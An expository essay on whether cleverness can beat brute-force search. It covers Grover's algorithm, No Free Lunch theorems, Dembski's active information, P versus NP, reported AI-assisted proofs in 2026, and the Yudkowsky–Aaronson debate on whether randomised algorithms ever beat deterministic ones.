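In the guessing game without hints, a genius does no better than anybody else, and the proof of this takes only a few lines.

### A test that says only yes or no

Suppose there are N candidates, exactly one of them passes, and each test answers only yes or no. Until the search ends every answer is "no", so the searcher never learns anything that could justify a change of plan. Any method therefore amounts to a list of candidates to test in order. If the winner is equally likely to be any candidate, it is equally likely to be first on the list, second or last. The average number of tests is

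(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2

Repeating a test only makes this worse. The proof covers every method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, so greater intelligence can't get around it. But it assumes that the searcher can run the test and can't look inside it, so it doesn't apply to a thief who takes the lock apart.

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a method that lets a quantum computer search N candidates with only about (π/4)√N tests, or 785 for a million candidates. The computer applies each test to a blend of all the candidates. Each candidate has a number called an amplitude, whose square is the chance that reading out the result gives that candidate.

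With four candidates, each amplitude starts at 1/2, so each candidate has a one in four chance of appearing. The test flips the sign of the winner's amplitude, which leaves 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. The computer then reflects every amplitude about that average. The three losers drop from 1/4 above the average to 1/4 below it, which is 0, while the winner rises from 3/4 below to 3/4 above, which is 1, so it is certain to appear. With a larger number of candidates, N, each round adds at most about 2/√N to the winner's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N.

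Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1997) that no quantum method can do much better. To identify the winner, a computer's state must differ noticeably from what it would be if there were no winner. Each test can shift the state only in proportion to the winner's amplitude. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1, so if nothing favours any of the N candidates in advance, the computer can give each one an amplitude of only about 1/√N. A noticeable difference therefore takes about √N tests.

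Grover's method needs about eight billion tests to find a 20-digit number. At a billion tests a second, that takes about eight seconds, compared with nearly 1,600 years for ordinary brute force. But the work still grows exponentially, increasing tenfold with every two added digits. Using it to search all proteins of 100 amino acids would take around 10^48 years at the same speed.

Quantum computers can be exponentially faster at some tasks, such as factoring large numbers, because those problems have structure that a quantum algorithm can use. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that an exponential gain always requires such structure, at least if we measure speed by how often the computer consults its input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on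 6 November 2026, and that its AI system had found a complete proof on the third day of computing.

### Averaging over every possible problem

Most tests give more information than a yes or no. An engineer who tests a bridge design learns how much weight it holds, and can use that to choose the next design. David Wolpert and William Macready showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that even using earlier results this way doesn't help when averaged over every possible problem.

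Their theorem concerns a finite set of candidates, each of which has one of a finite set of values. A function f assigns a value to every candidate. Let a and b be any two methods that never test the same candidate twice, and let d be a sequence of values that a searcher might see in m tests. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over all possible functions f. Added up over all functions, both methods are equally likely to see any given results, so neither can be better overall.

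We can check a small case by hand. Three points, A, B and C, lie in a row, and each has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. Two searchers each get two tests to find as many 1s as possible, and both test A first. One searcher expects nearby points to have similar values, and so tests B next if A is 1, or C if A is 0. The other does the opposite.

| Values of A, B, C | 1s found by the neighbourly searcher | 1s found by the contrarian |
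|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The neighbourly searcher gains where equal values sit together (0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0) and loses just as much where they alternate. The gains and losses must cancel because, whatever value A has, B is 1 in exactly half of the remaining functions, and so is C. Even with a million points, the values already seen give no information about the rest if every function counts equally.

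Some people take the theorem as an argument against general intelligence. In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet cited it as showing that no problem-solving method can beat chance across all possible problems, and concluded that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky replied that year that we don't live in a universe drawn at random from all possible ones. A mind can be general in the sense that matters if it copes with the problems this universe produces.

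Counting shows why the reply is right about the theorem. If each of 1,000 candidates has a value of 0 or 1, there are 2^1000 possible functions. Fewer than one in a million of them has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list of its values, because there are so few short descriptions. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, and any test that an engineer can state in a paragraph is a very rare exception.

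A little structure is enough to break the tie. If we delete the two alternating functions from the table, the neighbourly searcher finds seven 1s and the contrarian finds five. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that all methods perform equally on a set of functions if and only if shuffling the values among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The yes-or-no search with one winner meets this condition, since moving the winner gives another problem of the same kind.

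Still, the reply doesn't show how much structure real problems have, or whether one method can exploit all of it. Chollet could accept the whole reply and still hold that human intelligence is specialised for human problems, but he would need evidence other than the theorem.

### Accounting for the information in a search

If a search beats chance, the information that helped it must have come from somewhere. William Dembski, a mathematician and a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks turned this into a calculation in *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009). Let p be the chance that a blind search succeeds, and q the chance that the actual search succeeds with the same number of tests. They call the difference active information:

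active information = log₂(q/p)

In the guessing game, 20 blind guesses among a million numbers succeed one time in 50,000. With the hints "higher" and "lower", a player who uses them well always succeeds within 20 guesses. The active information is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and it measures how much the hints help that player.

In *The Search for a Search* (2010), William Dembski and Robert Marks argued that finding a good search method takes at least as much work as the method saves. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose that the available methods succeed, on average, no more often than blind search, which has a chance p. Then at most a fraction p/q of them can have a chance of q or more, or the average would be higher than p. In the guessing game, p is 1 in 50,000, so at most one method in 50,000 is certain to win, and picking such a method blindly takes at least as much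 luck as guessing the number blindly. Dembski takes this as support for intelligent design. He thinks that if evolution finds working organisms far more often than chance would, an intelligent source must have supplied the information.

Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption that nature's method was a blind pick from all the mathematically possible ones. In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2007), the mathematician Olle Häggström had already made this objection to Dembski's earlier use of the No Free Lunch theorem. If every assignment of fitness to DNA strings were equally likely, changing a single letter would be as disastrous as replacing the whole genome with a random string. But every child is born with dozens of new mutations, most of which do no noticeable harm. Similar genomes have similar fitness, and trial and error can use that structure.

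Joe Felsenstein and Tom English added in 2015 that most of the methods in Dembski and Marks's average do not use fitness. Organisms that reproduce, with fitter ones leaving more offspring, already do much better than that average. Wolpert was harsher about Dembski's earlier work, calling its treatment of his theorem "written in jello" because it was too vague to be right or wrong.

The critics have the stronger argument. Rain that falls on a mountain is far more likely to end up in the valley than a point picked at random on the map, so by this formula it has a lot of active information. Gravity and the slope account for all of it. Active information is a useful measure of how much structure a search has exploited, but we can't tell from a large number of bits whether anybody put the structure there.

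### Whether easy checking means easy finding

So far the searcher could run the test but not study it. Often a searcher can do both, as with a Sudoku, where all the rules and clues are on the page. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagines that a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But among three billion users there are more than 10^2,200 groups of 300. The employee can study the whole network, but nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

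P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can also solve every problem in NP that quickly.

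Tens of thousands of problems, including the one about Facebook, have turned out to be NP-complete. An efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. They also include colouring a map with three colours, planning a round trip within a given distance, and the satisfiability problem that SAT solvers work on.

Quanta Magazine (2023) explains that if P equals NP, some algorithm could solve enormous Sudokus, optimise global shipping, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs. The claim about searching all of design space would then be close to true, provided the algorithm was fast in practice. A machine could find any design of reasonable length that it knew how to check quickly, without trying all the others. The pi reply would also be right, because the machine would succeed through its method rather than by searching for long enough.

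Kurt Gödel asked a version of the question in March 1956, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel imagined a machine that decides whether a mathematical statement has a proof of length n. He used φ(n) for the number of steps that the best possible machine needs for the hardest statement. Trying every string of n symbols takes exponentially many steps, and Gödel wanted to know how many of them could be avoided. If φ(n) grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. If the machine found no proof for a very large n, there would be no reason to think further about the problem.

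Gödel described such a gain as cutting the work from N steps to log N or (log N)². The halving player makes this gain, going from a million guesses to 20. Gödel then asked how much one can improve in general on trying every case, and mentioned testing whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a way to do this test that makes no random choices and whose work grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits.

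In other problems, the best known method saves a lot of work, but not enough to make large cases manageable. Suppose we want to know whether some of 40 numbers add up to a given total. There are about a trillion possible selections. We can instead split the numbers into two lists of 20, each with only about a million possible sums. We sort one set of sums, then subtract each sum in the other set from the total and look for the difference in the sorted set by binary search. This replaces a trillion selections with about two million sums and a million quick look-ups. For n numbers, the work still grows exponentially, roughly as 2^(n/2) instead of 2^n.

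Until recently most researchers expected that every method for 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three variables, would also take exponential time. This was the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic soon released its own proof. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's method replaces the n in the exponent with something proportional to

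n × log log n / √(log n)

This change is enormous in theory but makes almost no difference at ordinary sizes. If we set the unknown constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables shrinks by 3%. It would shrink by half only at about 10^77 variables. The method also gives nothing new for the problem of sums or for planning round trips, because translating those into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

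The refutation weakens one common reason for believing that P and NP differ. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a list of reasons from two years earlier, and the first is that many people have looked for a fast method for satisfiability and failed. But before the refutation, many people had also failed to beat exponential time for 3-SAT. The refutation does less to weaken the next reason on the list, which is that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and that seems too much to hope for.

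### Hard problems with easy cases

All these classes describe the worst case, meaning the hardest input of each size. Fortnow points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm that shows it could be too slow to use, and that existing programs could handle every case people care about even if P differs from NP.

SAT solvers are the best example. Their technique of learning from failed cases, which was used in the Pythagorean triples proof, takes exponential time on the chessboard puzzle but solves many huge problems from chip design. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat this technique in practice.

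For round trips, too, people can find a nearly shortest route long before they can prove which route is shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, for which the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at worst less than a hundredth of one percent too long, which would be close enough for a company planning deliveries. Proving that it was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years on one computer.

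This bears on an objection from the 2011 discussion of Kruel's essay, that computational complexity may limit how far an AI can improve itself. If designing a better mind means solving problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, each improvement could take far more computation than the one before. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) argues that this objection needs too many doubtful premises. The hard cases may never come up, an approximate answer may be good enough, and an AI can sometimes solve an easier problem instead. People face the same limits, so the limits don't show that an AI couldn't far surpass us. A small advantage can also matter a lot, as when a slightly better chess player wins most games.

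Gwern is right that the objection doesn't follow from complexity theory alone. Nobody has shown that designing a better AI requires exact solutions to worst-case problems, and human engineers have improved computers for decades without them. But his reply doesn't show that the necessary problems are easy, and approximation also has limits.

Suppose we want to divide a group of people into two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) explains that this result makes even a slightly better guarantee NP-hard for many such problems. If P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee 88% in every case, though one might still achieve 99% in the cases that actually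 arise.

Some people deliberately make search problems hard. Designers of encryption systems, for example, want a key to be hard to find even for an attacker who knows the whole method, so they choose keys at random to remove any pattern. An AI can't rely on easy cases there, because the designers have worked to eliminate them.

### A shortcut that took decades to find

Linear programming means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Suppose a bakery has 6 kilos of flour and 8 hours of oven time. A loaf takes one kilo and one hour and earns 3 euros, while a cake takes one kilo and two hours and earns 4. If the bakery can make fractions of a loaf, there are infinitely many plans. The possible plans fill a shape with four corners on a graph, and the best corner always earns at least as much as any other plan.

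The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. It can start with no baking, move to six loaves for a profit of 18 euros, then to four loaves and two cakes for 20. Both neighbouring corners are worse, so it stops there. This is the best plan, because the structure of the problem guarantees that a corner with no better neighbour is the best of all.

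With 50 products there can be more than 10^15 corners, but the simplex method usually visits very few of them. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in which it visits every corner. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found a method that is efficient even in the worst case, but the number of steps in his proof depends on how many digits the data have. Researchers wanted a strongly polynomial method, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of products and limits. For a long time they had only partial answers. *Strong polynomiality of the simplex method for totally unimodular linear programming problems* (2017) reports a partial answer for a restricted class of problems.

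OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs on 24 November 2026. Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimisation theory, wrote in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026) that it solved one of the field's two big open problems.

The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges joins any two corners of such a shape. OpenAI disproved it on the same day. So in some problems, a searcher who starts at the wrong corner and moves only along the edges must take a very long path, even with perfect knowledge of where to turn. The shortcut exists, but it can't come from choosing better turns along the edges. Someone who looked only for ways to improve the simplex method might reasonably have concluded that there was no shortcut.

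### Proving that no shortcut exists

Proving that a problem has no shortcut requires ruling out every possible method, and almost nobody knew how to begin doing that for ordinary computer programs. Several results from November 2026 rule out shortcuts for restricted kinds of computation.

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in the late 1960s. OpenAI's models found a way to reach n^2.25 in October 2026 and proved in November that the exponent can go no lower. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found the lower bound more shocking than the method, because he had never expected proving such a bound to be much easier than proving that P differs from NP.

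Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November that the classes VP and VNP differ, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities whose formulas look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables work the same way, but with many more products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives a figure of more than six billion products for a 13 × 13 table.

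The determinant has a shortcut because of its minus signs. The table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 has determinant 4 − 6 = −2 and permanent 4 + 6 = 10. If we subtract three times the first row from the second, the second row becomes 0, −2. The determinant is still −2, but the permanent has changed from 10 to −2. Subtractions like this never change the determinant, so we can use them to fill one corner of a large table with zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For a 13 × 13 table, this takes fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. The method doesn't work for the permanent, because the subtractions can change its value.

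The new proofs show that no trick of a very broad kind can work for the permanent. They cover algebraic circuits, which are calculations that start from the entries of the table and fixed constants and only add and multiply, reusing intermediate results as often as they like. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs a circuit of size at least

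2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. This eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, adds that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known circuits have a size of about 2^n. The truth could lie anywhere in between. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound overtakes even n³ only for tables more than 134 million entries wide. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient general formula, but it doesn't show that permanents of practical size are hard.

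The proof about algebraic circuits doesn't settle P versus NP either. An ordinary program can inspect single digits, compare numbers and choose what to do next, but an algebraic circuit can do none of these. Fortnow warns that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary computation, and says the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P and NP differ. Aaronson put his confidence at 97%, lowered it to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the proofs about the permanent. They disagree about how close a proof is. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he now felt "in my bones" that one was not far off. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he didn't expect to see one "in my lifetime by man or machine". He compared using language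 models on the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon.

A commenter under Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so his confidence amounts to confidence that people would fail for centuries. Fortnow's record gives this some support, since he admitted in November that he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs by itself within five years. But Aaronson's hunch rests partly on how hard he had expected the matrix result to be. If he misjudged that, he may also have misjudged how much further there is to go.

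A proof that P and NP differ would rule out a single efficient method that solves every case of every such problem. It wouldn't settle which of the problems people actually have are easy. Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, anybody could do if P = NP that they can't already do by other means, and says examples are running out. P = NP also wouldn't help much with designs that are slow to check, such as a battery that needs a month of laboratory tests.

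## Whether a search gains anything from randomness

In the guessing game without hints, a player who draws numbers from a hat does as well as one who counts up from 1, as long as neither repeats a guess. Yet programmers often write randomised algorithms, which make some of their choices by chance, and some of these provably beat any deterministic algorithm, which makes no choices by chance.

### A lock with 160,000 combinations

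Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008) argues that adding randomness can improve a method only if some step of that method was doing worse than random. Somebody standing in a lava pit would do better to run in any direction than to stay put, but that doesn't make running at random a good method.

Yudkowsky's main example is a lock that takes four numbers in order, each with 20 possible values, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. A thief enters 0-0-0-0, sees that the lock stays shut, and keeps entering 0-0-0-0 forever. Guessing at random would be a huge improvement, but only because the thief didn't learn from the first failure that 0-0-0-0 is wrong. If the combination changed after every try, repeating 0-0-0-0 would be just as good as guessing at random.

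The random thief also doesn't keep track of which combinations have failed, so he sometimes repeats one. He needs 160,000 tries on average, and more than a third of the time he still hasn't found the right combination after that many. A thief who tries the combinations in order needs about 80,000 on average and never more than 160,000.

Suppose this lock, like some dial locks, opens when each number is within two of the right one, and its numbers are in a circle, so 19 is next to 0. Going through the combinations in order is now very slow, because the thief spends 8,000 tries on combinations that start with 0, when 64 well-spaced ones would have covered them all. A random guess opens the lock one time in 256, so a thief who guesses at random needs, on average, nearly 200 times fewer tries than one who goes in order. But a thief who knows about the tolerance can use only the numbers 2, 7,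 12 and 17, which cover the whole dial, leaving 4⁴ = 256 combinations to try.

| Method | Average tries, exact lock | Average tries, lock with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 0-0-0-0 | Opens one lock in 160,000, otherwise never | Opens one lock in 256, otherwise never |
| Guessing at random | 160,000 | 256 |
| Listing in order | 80,000 | 50,500 |
| Skipping by the tolerance | Opens one lock in 625, otherwise never | 128 |

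Each of the last two methods does very badly on one of the locks. A thief who doesn't know which lock he is facing can avoid this without guessing at random, by trying the 256 well-spaced combinations first and then all the others. This takes about 128 tries on average if the lock has the tolerance and 80,000 if it doesn't, half as many as random guessing in both cases.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought this was a general pattern. Yudkowsky's follow-up post *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) quotes Jaynes's maxim that for every randomised way of doing something there is "a nonrandomized way that delivers better performance but requires more thought".

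Hill-climbing is a harder case for the maxim. A hill-climbing program starts with one design, tests a few similar ones (its neighbours), moves to a better one and repeats. It can get stuck on a design that beats all its neighbours but is much worse than the best design. Programmers often deal with this by restarting the program from a random point, perhaps a thousand times, and keeping the best result. Yudkowsky replies that nearly all the benefit comes from knowing that good designs tend to have good neighbours. When such a program works badly, programmers change the rule for choosing among neighbours rather than look for a purer source of noise. Most programs use a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic calculation whose results lack obvious patterns.

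Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. Randomness helps against an opponent who could otherwise predict what you will do, and it is worth using when working out something better would take more effort than it saves. The second exception covers a great deal of practical computing, because nobody has time to think properly about many of the problems.

### Experts who disagree

The follow-up post examines a textbook proof that does seem to show that randomness helps. Suppose a forecaster asks n experts every day whether it will rain. Each expert starts with a weight of 1. The forecaster predicts whichever answer has more total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. This is the weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989.

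If the best expert makes m mistakes, we can work out a limit on M, the number the forecaster makes. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half the weight was on the wrong answer, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. So after M mistakes the total weight is at most n(3/4)^M. It can't be less than the best expert's own weight, which is (1/2)^m. Putting these together gives

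M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n)

In the randomised version, the forecaster predicts rain with a probability equal to the share of the weight on rain. If a fraction F of the weight is on the wrong answer, the chance of a mistake is F, and the total weight falls by a fraction F/2. Large chances of a mistake therefore always come with large losses of weight, and a similar calculation gives a limit on the expected number of mistakes:

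M ≤ 1.39 (m + log₂ n)

If the best of 16 experts is wrong ten times, the deterministic forecaster makes at most 33 mistakes, while the randomised one makes at most about 19 on average.

If 70% of the cards in a pack are blue and the rest are red, somebody who always bets on blue wins 70% of the time. Somebody who bets on blue 70% of the time and red 30% of the time wins only 58%. It should therefore seem odd that the randomised forecaster has the better guarantee, since it seems to be making the second kind of bet.

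Yudkowsky's explanation is that both limits describe the worst case, and the worst case for the deterministic forecaster is extremely contrived. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, slightly more than half the weight must be on the wrong answer, so that it learns as little as possible from the mistake, and whenever it is right, every expert must be right too. Only weather chosen with knowledge of the forecaster's weights would behave like this. The randomised forecaster does better because the proof assumes that the weather doesn't depend on the dice rolls. If the weather can depend on them, the better guarantee disappears, even though the forecasts are the same.

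He also objects that a method with a lower proven maximum number of errors isn't necessarily better. If one method has been proven to make at most 1,000 errors and another at most 100, both might actually make eight, and somebody might later prove that the first makes at most 90.

A simple example shows that the gap here is real, though the warning is fair in general. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather. Over 100 days, an adversary who sets the weather and knows a deterministic forecaster's method can make every one of its forecasts wrong. One of the experts will still be right on at least 50 days, and the randomised forecaster would make at most 71 mistakes on average over the same days. So no proof could give a deterministic method the randomised guarantee, but it is still debatable whether such weather is worth planning for.

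Yudkowsky predicted that on real problems, where the weather isn't telepathic, the deterministic version should do better. A commenter tried it with simulated experts who made their errors independently, and the randomised version did make more mistakes on average. Both did far better than their limits. (Another commenter enjoyed pointing out that testing an algorithm on random data is itself a randomised algorithm.)

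### Four looks instead of 250,001

In the same comments, Scott Aaronson gave the example of a string of n bits in which either a third or two thirds are 1s. Checking a few bits at random will very probably show which, while a deterministic method may have to check more than two thirds of the string. A critic objected that he was comparing a probable answer with a certain one, so Aaronson changed the example to one where both methods reach a certain answer.

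Suppose exactly a quarter of the bits are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to say which. Finding a single 1 is enough to answer. With a million bits, any deterministic method may need 250,001 looks, because an adversary who knows the method can place the 1s so that the first 250,000 looks find only 0s. Each half would still have at least 250,000 unseen places, enough to hold all the 1s.

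If the searcher looks at places at random, half the looks land in the half that contains the 1s, and half of those find a 1. Each look has a one in four chance of success, so the searcher needs about four looks on average. (Aaronson first said two, and a commenter corrected him.) This holds for every possible string, and the chance of needing more than 100 looks is about one in three trillion.

The advantage vanishes, though, when we average over all such strings. A deterministic method that looks alternately at the left and right halves needs about 3.5 looks on average, slightly fewer than the random one. Aaronson accepted that randomness never helps if we fix the probability of each input, because a randomised method is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. Yudkowsky said he didn't dispute Aaronson's example. He only wanted people to say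 that they were assuming an adversarial superintelligence who could read everything in their minds except the random bits, instead of saying "in the worst case".

Aaronson agreed that his field assumes the worst case, and called theoretical computer science "basically mathematicized paranoia". He said it does this because a programmer usually has only the foggiest idea of what inputs a program will get. Yudkowsky had said that once you know the probabilities, you should work with those instead, but Aaronson answered that knowing them was a very big condition to meet.

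Aaronson's worry applies even without telepaths, as sorting shows. The quicksort method picks one item from a list, puts everything smaller on one side and everything larger on the other, then does the same to each side. If it always picks the first item, its worst case is a list that is already in order. Sorting a million items then takes about 500 billion comparisons, compared with about 25 million on average if it picks at random. People often sort lists that are already in order, so this can happen without anyone being malicious.

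Other commenters turned this into a general argument. A short program's worst-case input is also easy to describe, so it is more likely to come up in practice than a typical jumbled input. Ordinary bad luck can therefore trigger the worst case of a program without randomness, while a randomized program's worst case would require an adversary who could predict its random choices.

Yudkowsky answered that an environment too orderly to treat as random probably has enough order to be worth exploiting. This works for quicksort up to a point, since a programmer who expects sorted lists can pick the middle item instead, but then has to consider what other patterns might turn up. Picking at random takes almost no extra work and deals with all of them. Some commenters called this "laziness", but I don't think that is much of an objection.

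### Steinhardt's case for randomness

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took Aaronson's side in 2014. He accepted that somebody who assigns a probability to everything never needs to toss a coin, because tossing a coin to choose between two options is worth the average of their values, and at least one option is worth that much or more. But he thought this was a reason to be less strict about assigning a probability to everything.

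Two of his examples involve other people. A rock-paper-scissors player who keeps losing can stop losing by choosing at random, and the opponent only has to be a better player, not a superintelligence. Chance can also make a trade possible. Suppose you own something that is worth $800 to you and $1,000 to me, but I have only $500. I can pay $450 for a 50% chance of getting it, and we each gain $50 on average. These examples show that randomness is useful, but they have little to do with search. Yudkowsky had already made an exception for opponents, and the 50% chance in the trade is a way to sell half of something that can't be divided.

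Steinhardt's argument from software design matters more here. Programmers build large systems from parts that other people will reuse for purposes nobody foresaw. A sorting routine that works well only if its inputs follow certain probabilities is a bad part, because nobody can check that condition by looking at a single input, and every program that uses the routine also depends on it. A routine with a guarantee for every input avoids both problems, and randomness is often the most efficient way to get one.

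He also pointed to experiments. If doctors give a new drug to their morning patients and an old one to their afternoon patients, the two groups may differ in age or employment. Assigning patients at random guards against differences that nobody has thought of. A researcher who knew every relevant difference could balance the groups better by hand, but people usually run experiments because they lack that kind of knowledge.

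Mathematicians have also used chance to prove that things exist. Suppose we toss a coin for every pair among 1,000 people to decide whether they are friends or strangers. The chance that some group of 20 are all friends or all strangers is less than one in 10^15. So arrangements without such a group must exist, and a random arrangement will almost certainly be one. Steinhardt noted that for some properties of this kind, nobody had found a systematic construction. When nearly every candidate has the desired property, picking one at random can be much easier than constructing one.

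### Whether coin tosses ever save much time

Randomised tests for prime numbers rely on the same abundance. Quanta Magazine's *How Randomness Improves Algorithms* (2023) explains the idea with a theorem of Pierre de Fermat's. If N is prime, then x^N − x is a multiple of N for every whole number x. To test 15, we can try x = 2. Dividing 2¹⁵ − 2 = 32,766 by 15 leaves a remainder of 6, so we can tell that 15 isn't prime without finding its factors. A few composite numbers pass Fermat's test for every x, but refined versions catch those too. With these versions, most choices of x expose any given composite number, though nobody knows in advance which choices will work.

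P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved efficiently, and BPP is the corresponding class for algorithms that may toss coins. These algorithms have the same limit on steps, but they may give the wrong answer up to a third of the time on any input. The exact fraction is unimportant, because running the algorithm 1,000 times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to below one in 10^24. Everything in P is also in BPP, since an algorithm doesn't have to use its coins. The P versus BPP question is whether the two classes are equal.

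Most researchers think P and BPP are equal, which would mean that randomness never turns an impossibly long calculation of this kind into a manageable one. Aaronson's million-bit example doesn't contradict this. Reading 250,001 bits takes far longer than reading four, but it is still less work than reading the whole input once, which P allows. A proof that P = BPP would not fully vindicate Jaynes, who promised better performance from deterministic methods, because one could be a million times slower and still satisfy the theorem.

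Chen and Tell (2023), in *New ways of studying the BPP = P conjecture*, describe why people expect the classes to be equal. Researchers keep picking out a problem that seems to need randomness, and then somebody finds a good deterministic method for it. Testing for primes went this way in 2002. There are two fresh examples from 2026:

- In June, five researchers found a fast deterministic method for pairing people off with willing partners when many processors work in parallel. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes this as a central problem that had been open since the 1980s.
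- In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, in time proportional to the size of the input. Only a randomised method had been that fast. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas.

Both fit Jaynes's remark about needing more thought. The randomised method for networks dates from 1995, and it took another 31 years to find a non-random one. The newer method only matches the older one's rate of growth.

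One important problem where randomness still helps is testing whether a complicated algebraic expression always equals zero. Multiplying out 50 brackets with two terms each can give 2⁵⁰ terms, about a quadrillion. It is much easier to substitute random numbers and calculate the result. If the expression isn't always zero and its highest power is 100, random whole numbers from 1 to a million will give zero at most one time in 10,000. Nobody knows a deterministic method that is fast for every such expression.

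### Replacing coin tosses with hard problems

The main plan for proving that P = BPP is to replace the coin tosses with bits that look random enough. In this field, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. It works if no program below a certain size behaves noticeably differently when given these bits instead of real coin tosses.

Suppose an algorithm tosses 1,000 coins. We can't try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes. But if a generator can produce the 1,000 bits from a 20-bit seed, we can use brute force on the much smaller set of seeds, running the algorithm on all 2²⁰ of them (about a million) and taking the majority answer. This procedure involves no chance, because it tries every seed.

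In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that good enough generators exist if there is a problem that a computer can solve in exponential time but that no circuit much smaller than exponential can solve, even with a different circuit for each input length. Roughly, if small circuits can't predict a function's values, those values can stand in for coin tosses, an idea that builds on earlier work by Noam Nisan and Wigderson. Chen and Tell explain that the theorem also works in reverse, so generators of this kind exist only if such a problem does.

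Surprisingly, if some problems have no shortcut, then randomness gives no exponential speedup on any problem in BPP. The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026 shows that people can be wrong about which problems are hard, but it doesn't contradict the assumption here, because a problem much harder than 3-SAT could still have no shortcut.

The replacement can take an impractical amount of computation. Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) report in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* that the most efficient generator known under the standard assumption needs a seed about eight times as long as the logarithm of the program's size. For a program of 1,000 steps, that means about 10^24 possible seeds. Under stronger assumptions, the number falls to little more than 1,000.

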